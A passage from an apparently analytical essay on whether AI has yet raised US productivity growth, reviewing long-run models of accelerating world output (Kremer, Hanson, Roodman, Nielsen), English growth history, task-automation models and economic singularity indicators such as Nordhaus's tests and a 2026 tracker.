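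The timing argument is strong for growth before 2023, when very few firms used generative AI. It is weaker for growth since then, because one cause can replace another. If the recovery in supply chains raised growth in 2023 and AI raised it in 2025, the data would look like one long pickup that began before AI contributed.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI's impact is already visible in US productivity statistics. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–17 to 2.0% in 2017–24. They attribute half of this 1.2-point rise to software, including the research that goes into making it.

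The method resembles the growth accounting used for steam and electricity. In 2017–24, software producers made up about 6.3% of the business economy and their total factor productivity grew by 5.6% a year, which added almost 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Software capital earned about 6.9% of income and grew by nearly 10% a year relative to hours worked, which added almost 0.7 points. Together, these added about 1.0 point, compared with 0.4 in the earlier period.

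This is good evidence that software mattered, but much weaker evidence about AI, because the calculation includes all business software, such as payroll systems and databases. Bontadini and colleagues say that further research is needed to show whether the acceleration came from advances in AI. They start the later period in 2017 because researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models that year, but few firms had any use for them until several years later.

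The acceleration also looks large because productivity growth was unusually weak in the earlier period, 2012–17. The 2.0% rate is only half a percentage point above the 1.5% average for the whole 2007–19 business cycle.

### How the findings fit together

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compare and what they count as AI.

| Source | Comparison | What stands for AI | Conclusion |
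|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, in Ma | 2025 with the previous decade | Timing and examples from heavy users | The gains have begun |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 2017–24 with 2012–17 | All software and software research | Software accounts for half of a 1.2-point rise |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Late 2022 to mid-2025 with 2010–19 | Share of firms using AI | AI use explains little of the national gain |
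| Carollo and colleagues | Recent years with the period before generative AI | Mainly generative AI | Small effects so far |
| St. Louis Fed | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 with 2010–26 | The information sector | Possible early signs |

Software could have added 0.6 points to growth since 2017 even if generative AI added almost nothing, because that figure includes years of ordinary software and older kinds of machine learning. AI could also have made its heaviest users more productive without much effect on national productivity, if those users are still a small part of the economy.

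The estimates also depend on how investment is treated. Bontadini and colleagues count the growth of software capital as part of software's contribution. Someone who looked only at TFP would leave most of that out and find a smaller effect in the same economy. If firms' unrecorded investment is large, all of these studies could understate AI users' output.

### What the data exclude

US productivity grew 2.4% a year over 2023–25, 0.9 percentage points above the average for 2007–19. With annual fluctuations of 2 points, the 95% interval for the change in trend runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.4. The data therefore exclude a lasting rise of 3.5 points or more since generative AI became widely available, whatever the cause. They are consistent with both no change and the 1.3-point rise that Brynjolfsson's figures imply.

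A rough calculation suggests that AI alone is unlikely to have added 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. The businesses in the productivity figures produce about three quarters of US GDP, so AI would have had to raise their output by about $300 billion that year. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, spending on AI computing rose by about $130 billion in 2025, and roughly half of all AI computing went to research and training. So each extra dollar spent on running AI models would have had to raise output by four or five dollars. A very useful technology might do that, but such a large effect is hard to reconcile with Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms use AI little or not at all.

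The evidence up to mid-2026 is consistent with AI having added a few tenths of a point to US productivity growth, or close to nothing. The evidence that productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI is the reason. We can infer little from this about later AI systems or larger effects in the future. Bontadini and colleagues project that AI could eventually add as much as 1 point a year to US productivity growth.

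The most useful new evidence would be productivity growth that stays high after data centre spending levels off, since the boost from construction should then disappear. Faster TFP growth in industries that use AI heavily but don't produce it would also strengthen the case that AI has raised productivity growth.

*Productivity Bite* suggests comparing the United States with Europe, which adopted computers more slowly in the 1990s. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe, so a widening gap would fit their account. But if the United States builds more data centres than Europe, that alone could make its labour productivity grow faster, so the comparison should also use total factor productivity (TFP).

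## Testing whether world output has accelerated over the long run

Data for one country cover a century or two at most, which is too short to show whether growth keeps accelerating, but estimates of world output go back much further. In Roodman's series, output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Average growth rose from about 0.04% a year between 1 and 1000 CE to 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

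Researchers disagree about how world economic growth reached its present rate. Some think growth has been accelerating all along, because a larger economy tends to grow faster. If so, further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Others think there were a few long periods of roughly constant growth, separated by transitions such as the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that in this case, growth may stay near its present rate for longer, but could then jump to a much faster one.

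### The forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster and two colleagues gave a reason for the first view in 1960. People copy one another's inventions, so a larger population might grow faster. Without this copying, two groups that each grew by 1% a year would also grow by 1% a year in total, whether or not they met. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, which means that b was close to 1.

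When b is exactly 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. The table compares actual population with a simplified curve of this kind, which equals the actual population in 1960 and reaches infinity at the end of 2026.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% |
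| 1970 | 3.6 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.5 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2019 | 25 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.5% | 1.1% |

After thirty years the curve was still within 5% of the actual population. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, and by 1990 it was a percentage point below the rate the curve implied. Population size depends mostly on past growth, so it can stay close to a curve long after growth has stopped following it. One day before the end date, the population on this curve is about 74 trillion, while the actual population in November 2026 was a little over 8 billion.

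### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth that combines two older claims. The first is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use each idea. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when most people live near subsistence, extra food leads to a larger population rather than a richer one.

Suppose output depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land is fixed:

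output = A × P^(1 − α)

Here α measures how much the shortage of land matters. Income per person is then A × P^(−α). If income per person always returns to subsistence, population has to grow at 1/α times the rate of technology. If α is one half, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 2% more people. If technology also grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, c × P, then

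population growth = (c/α) × P

This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years by relating growth between each pair of dates to population at the earlier date. According to Roodman, the estimate of b was 1.22 (standard error 0.11) using data up to 1960, and 1.03 in another version.

A second test relied less on the ancient figures. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and Kremer's mechanism predicts that technology would then advance fastest in the largest region. By about 1500, population density matched the regions' order by size, from Europe, Asia and Africa together down through the Americas, Australia and Tasmania to Flinders Island, where everyone had died out. This fits the theory, but five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in climate and in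 the plants and animals available for farming.

### A few constant growth rates

The economist Robin Hanson fitted the rival description to data on world output. In the May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economy passes through three "modes", each with its own constant growth rate.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
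| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

During a transition, total growth is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the new rate gets more weight as the new mode expands. One extra parameter per transition controls how sudden the change is. Hanson found that the change to farming was sharp, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry was very gradual, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

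The average error of this model was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. That comparison favours the modes, but they also had more freedom to fit the data, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only two or three.

A fairer test of Hanson's model is how well it predicted later growth. In 2020, when the model's farming and industrial parts are equal, its growth rate is halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth in 2010–19 was about 3.6%. Hanson revised the model later in 2000, so this tests only the May version.

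### Roodman's model

Roodman's model is the most careful attempt to fit one continuing acceleration to the whole record. Its equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+b) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+b))·dW

Y is world output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first bracket gives the expected change. Dividing it by Y gives the expected growth rate, s·Y^b + δ. The term s·Y^b comes from reinvestment, which has a larger effect in a larger economy if b is positive. δ allows for steady decay, such as lost knowledge, and its estimated value is tiny. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every moment, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

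Roodman included randomness for several reasons. Events such as the Black Death and the world wars affect later growth too, because a smaller economy has less to reinvest. Kremer's method adds an independent error to each observation, so it misses this effect. The observations are also between nine and 5,000 years apart, and a model that builds up from tiny steps can treat all these gaps consistently. In simulated histories where the true b was known, estimates from Roodman's method varied by about 0.05 and those from Kremer's by 0.14.

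Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Even with randomness included, output in the fitted model almost certainly becomes infinite. Starting from the economy of 2019, the median date for this is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data give values of b from 0.43 to 0.63 and median dates from 2041 to 2073. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar range for b, 0.5 to 0.75.

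These figures are conditional on the model being right, and Roodman found clear signs that it is incomplete. He fitted the model only to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The figures since 1960 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. A formal test on the model fitted to all the data rejects that, with a p-value of 0.007.

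The next table compares growth in Roodman's series with the rate the fitted equation gives for the size of the economy at the start of each period. The last column shows when output would become infinite if growth continued hyperbolically from the middle of the period, with b at 0.55.

| Period | Actual annual growth | Growth from the equation | Implied date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
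| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.02% | 40 CE |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.08% | 940 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 4770 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% | 2350 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.32% | 2580 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.40% | 2110 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.56% | 2060 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1980 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2030 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.7% | 2000 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2050 |
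| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 2060 |

The equation captures the enormous overall rise in growth, but it is often wrong by a factor of two or more. Based on the last column, an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output in Roman times, while the early medieval record would have pointed to the 48th century. This contradicts a popular version of the argument in the blog post *1960*, which says that economic progress always pointed to infinity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two, and that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist could have predicted it. Roodman's own fits often failed on the earliest data and became stable only around 1500.

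Roodman also makes a theoretical argument that does not rely on ancient data. Textbook models produce steady growth because economists assume that some inputs, such as population or technology, grow at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, as seems reasonable over thousands of years, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either shrinks or accelerates. This makes acceleration easier to explain than two centuries of near-constant growth in US output per head. But the argument covers only one family of models, and those two centuries are among the best-measured parts of the record.

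### How much of the early record is guesswork?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

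Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Many of the early figures in this literature come from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their description of their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman both use estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who later said his treatment of the subject had not been very professional.

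Roodman takes margins of error from a database built for climate research: 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Errors of that size can make a slowdown look like acceleration. In Roodman's series, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in 1 CE was one and a half times the estimate, growth instead slowed from 0.041% to 0.037% a year.

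Roodman tested for this problem by raising or lowering all the figures, the oldest ones most. The estimate of b ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, which suggests that it is not very sensitive to an error that shifts the whole early record in the same direction. The test is much less informative about an error at a single date, such as 1 CE, which makes growth look too fast on one side of that date and too slow on the other.

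Combining sources can also create a false acceleration. *World population 500BC* traces a sudden surge in one widely used chart to a single figure, for 400 BCE, taken from a different author than the figures around it. Plotting the two sources separately turns the surge into a gentle rise.

Another awkward feature of the early record is that McEvedy and Jones show almost no population growth between 200 and 500 CE, as *The lost millennium* notes. Roodman's equation predicts that output would grow by about 80% over those three centuries. A run of bad luck could explain the difference, and so could bad data, since the climate researchers' database shows no such pause.

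### Is b above zero?

Garfinkel also fitted Kremer's equation to only the population figures up to 1700. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so zero, which means constant growth, was well within it. When Garfinkel added later data step by step, b did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made b significant earlier, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

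Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mainly testing whether b equals 1, as Kremer had found, when the important question is whether b is above zero. Growth is hyperbolic for any positive b, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The correction is fair, because rejecting b = 1 rules out Kremer's version but does not rule out slower kinds of hyperbolic growth. But Garfinkel's interval also includes zero, so the figures up to 1700 are compatible with both constant growth and a good deal of acceleration.

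Adding the modern data makes b clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would do the same. For example, suppose an economy grows by 0.1% a year when its size is 1, 10 and 100, and by 3% a year when its size is 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Growth never accelerates within either period, yet regressing the logarithm of growth on the logarithm of size gives b = 0.38, and the fitted line explains 77% of the variation. A positive b for the whole record therefore shows that growth was faster when the economy was large than when it was small. Showing that growth rose continuously also requires a positive b within the long periods between transitions, where the data are worst.

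Roodman also replied that any curve can fit any data if its errors are left unspecified, so someone who prefers a few transitions should say what kind of errors to expect, as Kremer and Roodman did. He added that transitions do not guarantee stability, since Hanson's model implies that another, much faster mode could follow. He accepts that the acceleration may have come in episodes.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too poor to use. He still thought continuous acceleration more likely, because it needs fewer parameters than three separate growth rates and fits the period after 1500 much better, when growth rose repeatedly over four centuries. Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry could easily take centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost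 early in that period.

The record since 1500 rules out a sudden switch between two constant growth rates. A slow transition can take almost any shape, so the idea is hard to test and the record cannot exclude it.

### Why more figures are not always more evidence

A data series can cover many dates but contain very few measurements. Suppose historians have estimates for the years 1 and 1000, and someone fills in the centuries between them at a constant growth rate. The series then has ten periods of steady growth, although only one change was estimated. A statistical test will favour constant growth because of how the gap was filled, and would favour acceleration if the gap had been filled with an accelerating curve.

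Roodman gives this as a reason for not using the climate researchers' database, which includes many interpolated values. Yet Roodman's output series has some of the same weakness. It contains 36 figures from 10,000 BCE onwards, 21 of them for dates before 1500. Only two of those 21, for the years 1 and 1000, use a historian's estimate of income per person for that date. The figure for 10,000 BCE assumes a subsistence income of $400, and Roodman fills in the rest by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in the series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death. For most of the period before 1500, the output series contains little information beyond the population figures.

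The same is true of the data Hanson used, which come from the economist Brad DeLong. He estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two observed from the early 19th century to the Second World War.

Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Kremer and Angus Maddison, whose estimates dominate the study of long-run output, both relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for early populations. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this similarity to authors copying and adjusting one another's work.

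Even with perfect data, the sample would be small. The choice between the two descriptions depends largely on whether growth rose between the major transitions, and there have been only two of those since 10,000 BCE, so the answer depends on how heavily one penalises extra parameters and how much random variation one allows. *A note on historical economic growth*, written after this debate, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems right for the period since 1500, but for earlier periods the ambiguity matters more than the fit.

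### The straight line in Nielsen's chart

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, claims much more certainty. If b is 1, the quantity 1/GDP falls by the same amount every year, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line sloping down to zero. Nielsen plotted Maddison's figures in this way and fitted a line from 1000 to 1955:

1/GDP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year

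GDP is in billions of dollars, and the line reaches zero in 1972. Because the data points lie so close to this line, Nielsen concludes that there was no economic take-off and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth.

The chart cannot support that conclusion, because taking reciprocals squeezes the modern economy into a thin strip at the bottom. When the chart starts in the year 1000, the sixfold growth in output between 1870 and 1955 all falls within the lowest ninth of its height. In 1913, output in Roodman's series was about 40% higher than on Nielsen's line, but that gap is less than 2% of the chart's height. Nielsen notes that reciprocals magnify errors when output is small, but they also shrink errors when output is large, which is where an effect of the Industrial Revolution would appear.

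An economy with just two constant growth rates would look almost as straight on the chart. Suppose output grows by 0.17% a year from 1000 to 1700 and by 1.1% a year from 1700 to 1955, starting and ending at the actual figures. Its curve stays within a tenth of the chart's height of Nielsen's line, even though its output in 1820 is twice the recorded amount. On a logarithmic scale, the kink in 1700 would be obvious.

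The early part of the line is also based on little data. Maddison has no figures between 1 and 1000 or between 1000 and 1500, so for its first five centuries the line only joins two estimates. The figure for the year 1 is 77% above the line. It is also about a third higher than Roodman's figure for the same year, mainly because Maddison assumed a larger population in Asia.

Nielsen's regional results are also a problem because the fitted lines reach zero at different dates: 1929 for Western Europe, 2040 for Asia and, on the earlier of two lines, 2473 for Africa. If regions follow hyperbolas with different end dates, their total does not follow a hyperbola, so the straight line for the world is at best an approximation.

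### When growth began in England

England has much better records than the world as a whole. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. It relies mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for such a long period.

When land is scarce and technology stays the same, more workers mean lower wages. In logarithms,

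wage = constant + productivity − α × population

If researchers know α, they can calculate productivity from the wage and population series. They can estimate α from the Black Death, because it reduced the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages or technology. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630, wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies that productivity had hardly changed. After that, wages and population rose together, which requires better technology.

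In their full model, productivity growth is zero from 1250 to 1590, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Sustained growth therefore began well before steam power, but at first it was so slow that productivity would have taken about 350 years to double.

This evidence counts against the simplest form of both views. Three and a half centuries without measurable progress are hard to reconcile with a smooth acceleration. A sudden jump in the late 18th century also fits poorly, because slow growth had already begun around 1600. The evidence fits a transition lasting two centuries or more. But it covers only one country, so it cannot settle the question for the world, and the margin of error around the estimate of zero growth includes the very slow productivity growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200–1500.

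Estimates also differ between researchers, even for England. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. An earlier series by Gregory Clark shows almost no increase over those years, while Robert Allen's figures for farming alone show a rise of 162%. The size of the measured jump around 1810 depends partly on how the model treats land. Steam power made production less dependent on land, and the jump is much larger if the model ignores this.

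The English data also raise doubts about using population as a measure of technology. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before the Industrial Revolution, the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Over a few hundred years, changes in population can therefore reflect disease more than technology. Kremer's assumption that income stays at subsistence is reasonable over thousands of years, but much less so for comparing one century with the next.

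### The slowdown after 1960

By the second half of the 20th century, growth had stopped following the hyperbolic path. For world output, the date of the break depends on which curve is used. Nielsen puts it at about 1955, but with Roodman's lower value of b, actual growth fell below the equation's rate only around 1980. The gap then widened. The equation gives growth of 6.0% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 2010 and 7.1% for one the size of the world's in 2019, but actual growth between those years averaged 3.6%.

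The shortfall from 2010 to 2019 was at least 2.4 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Since 1973, annual world growth has typically differed from its average by about 1.2 points, so a nine-year average is uncertain by about 0.4 points.

Roodman's model makes the conflict look milder than this because its shocks get larger as the economy grows. For an economy of 2010's size, the fitted equation implies that annual growth swings randomly by about 9 percentage points, more than seven times as much as it actually does. With that much noise, even a decade of slow growth is not very unusual. Roodman chose this form of noise because it makes the equation solvable, and warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

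The usual explanation for the slowdown is demographic. Kremer's mechanism depends on people having more children when output rises. Roodman cites UN figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. According to the economist Oded Galor, better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. As a result, higher output no longer led to faster population growth.

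This explains the end of accelerating population growth well, but only part of the slowdown in output.

| Annual growth | 1950–73 | 1973–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 4.9% | 3.4% | −1.5 points |
| Population | 1.9% | 1.5% | −0.5 points |
| Output per person | 2.9% | 1.9% | −1.0 points |

Slower population growth directly accounts for about a third of the fall. The end of post-war catch-up in Western Europe and Japan explains some of the rest.

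Falling birth rates cannot explain why output per person failed to accelerate. World population was two and a half times as large in 2019 as in 1960. If technology improved in proportion to the number of people, as in Kremer's model, it should have been improving two and a half times as fast. Instead, growth in output per person fell from 3.0% a year in the 1960s to 2.4% in 2010–19. So the link between population and technological progress must have weakened too. New ideas may have become harder to find, so that each one takes more researchers. Roodman accepts that this may be true of the past fifty years, but finds no clear sign of it over the longer record.

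## Recognising a transformative technology before output responds

Whether economists can foresee a transformative technology from past output depends on how the technology arrives. If growth speeds up smoothly, earlier figures show part of the rise. If an invention suddenly moves the economy to a faster growth rate, those figures show no sign of it. If machines take over one task after another, growth can look ordinary until people have few tasks left, and then climb steeply.

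### Smooth acceleration and sudden shifts

In the earlier example of a hyperbolic economy, where growth starts at 3% and b is 0.55, growth takes 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12% and fewer than 8 more to reach 24%. A well-designed test would detect the acceleration after about 24 years, when growth is 5%. People would then have another 30 years of warning before growth reached 30%, the level that Davidson (2021) calls explosive in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

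World growth has not accelerated like this for about half a century. Davidson, too, links this to falling birth rates, which meant that higher output no longer led to a larger workforce. If AI could do people's work, higher output could again lead to more labour, and growth might start to accelerate. But the acceleration would start from a steady growth rate, so recent data would show no sign of it beforehand.

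The same is true of any unforeseen shift. Suppose growth is 2% until a discovery in 2035 raises it to 10%. The figures up to 2034 would be the same if nobody made the discovery, so they cannot be used to predict the shift. The only guide left is how often such shifts have happened, and two in twelve thousand years (farming and industry) are too few to give a useful estimate. A shift that large would at least be obvious soon after it happened. With annual fluctuations of 2 percentage points, the first year's figures would probably be enough to detect it.

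### Automation held back by the remaining human tasks

Suppose one unit of output requires 100 different tasks, each taking an hour of work. The tasks are complements, which means that more of one cannot make up for less of another. With 100 hours of labour, the economy produces one unit. Now machines take over a share a of the tasks at no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. A unit then needs only 100 × (1 − a) hours, so

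output = 1/(1 − a)

If a rises by 2 percentage points a year, the growth rate is 0.02/(1 − a).

| Year | Share of tasks automated | Output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 | 20% |

Growth accelerates even though automation proceeds at a steady pace, because automating 2 tasks saves 2% of people's labour when they do 100 tasks but 20% when they do only 10. The path is a hyperbola with b equal to 1, like Kremer's, although output does not feed back into technology here. A series that fits a hyperbola therefore does not prove that reinvestment caused the growth.

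Output data provide a little warning in this example. Over the first ten years, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5%. Even the best test for this path would need about 25 years to detect the change reliably. By then machines do half the tasks, and growth of 20% is about 20 years away.

There may also be no acceleration to detect. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at about 2%, even though people do only 36% of the original tasks after fifty years. In that case, an invention that doubled the pace of automation would double growth without warning.

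The United States may have been on a path of this kind. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so moving work from people to machines raises growth. In an earlier version, they calculated that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, essentially all TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that decades of unremarkable growth depended on continuing automation.

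The example overstates the gains, since real machines cost money and workers need time to change jobs. If no workers moved, output would not rise at all, because the remaining tasks would get no more labour than before. Some tasks may also never be automated. If automation stopped at 90%, growth would climb to 20% and then fall to zero, with output ten times its original level. Until automation stopped, the output data would be identical to those of an economy heading for full automation.

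### How well past trends predicted later ones

In *Trend TFP Growth in the United States*, Crafts and Mills (2017) used quarterly TFP figures for US business from 1947 to 2016 to test forecasts that rely on recent growth. For each date, they estimated the trend from the previous 20 or 25 years with a Kalman filter and compared it with average growth over ten-year periods, adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and machines.

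| Forecast made in | Estimated trend | Average growth over the ten years that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 2% | A little over 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s | As low as 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Mid-2000s | About 1.2% | Below 0.5% |

The forecasts missed every major change in the period: the slowdown of the 1970s, the acceleration of the 1990s and the slowdown after it. A test for breaks over the whole history found only one, in 1973, with trend growth of 2.1% before it and 0.8% after. Crafts and Mills note that a model with breaks is unsuited to forecasting because nobody knows in advance when a break will occur.

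Some of these swings may be noise. Unadjusted quarterly TFP growth had a standard deviation of almost 3.5 percentage points at an annual rate, enough to move a ten-year average by about 0.6 points by chance. When Crafts and Mills used the full history, their estimate of the trend drifted only from about 1.5% in 1967 to 1.0% in 2016. The forecasts would have been poor either way, because noise is no easier to predict than a real change.

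People who reasoned from the technology instead of the data did no better. In 1939 the economist Alvin Hansen said that the great new industries needed for a full recovery were not yet available. Yet the decades from the 1930s to the 1960s had the fastest TFP growth in US history. In 2000 Greenspan suggested that people might look back on the current period as a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation. Productivity growth faded a few years later.

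### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Because output is a poor guide, some economists look for other changes that a transformation should bring. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of an article published in 2021, Nordhaus (2017) uses "singularity" to mean the point at which growth passes 20% a year.

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when their relative price changes. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. Eventually capital earns nearly all income, and

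growth = h + s × (output/capital)

where h is the rate at which capital improves and s is the share of output that people save. The ratio of output to capital itself grows at the rate h, so growth keeps rising. If the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks instead, and slow-growing labour holds the economy back.

In a simulation with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes off after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

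Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for errors in measurement.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly |
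| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes |
| Rising productivity outside information technology that official accounts miss | No |

For the two signs that were present, Nordhaus extended past trends to estimate when each share would reach 80%. Capital's share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share would take more than a century. These dates mean little because a straight-line projection assumes there is no acceleration, which is what the tests are meant to detect, so the direction of each result is more useful.

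### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 indicators for the United States that Brynjolfsson and colleagues update every month. They kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. They dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because timely estimates are hard to get, and the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Firms might build many machines before output responds, which would raise the ratio, but better machines would later produce more per unit of capital and lower it.

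Two of the new indicators measure how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital rather than workers across its whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for some product, no human labour would go into making it at any stage. For electronics, this would be a sign that machines could reproduce themselves.

The researchers judge each indicator against simulated histories:

1. They fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and allow deviations from the trend to carry over from one period to the next.
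2. They generate many artificial histories from this model and fit the model again to each one, so that the results reflect uncertainty about the trend.
3. They project each history beyond 2019, but hold the trend flat at its 2010 level.
4. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence of transformation, and one at the 95th or above is strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence.

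| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth, TFP growth, labour productivity growth, growth in energy consumption, capital's supply-chain share in electronics, the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate, growth in electricity generation, information equipment as a share of business equipment, software as a share of software and research assets |
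| Strong | Capital's share of income, software and research as a share of business assets |

The lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators show at least mild evidence. If nothing were happening, two or three would still do so on average, because each would have a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold. If the indicators were also independent, two or more would show strong evidence about 12% of the time. Six positive readings are more than chance would normally produce, but several of the indicators overlap, and the flat baseline makes positive readings easier to get.

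A share that rose by 0.3 points a year before 2019 and has kept rising at that rate will be almost 5 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If it normally fluctuates by about one point, the rules would classify the rise as strong evidence, even though the trend has not changed.

Both strong signals are of this kind. The lab describes each in its notes as continuing a historical upward trend, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising in data that ended in 2015. The lab chose the flat baseline because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. That baseline is reasonable for judging how far the economy has moved towards no longer needing labour, but judging whether AI has changed the economy's direction requires comparing the signals with the old trend extended to 2026. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons, and Nordhaus suspected that housing and measurement problems accounted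 for part of the rise.

The supply-chain shares come closer to measuring the work that still needs people, which is what matters in the automation example. In July, the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century.

Month-to-month changes deserve little weight. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports seven neutral, three mild and two strong readings for May, and the only change in the July update is one more mild reading.

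### Real interest rates as a forecast

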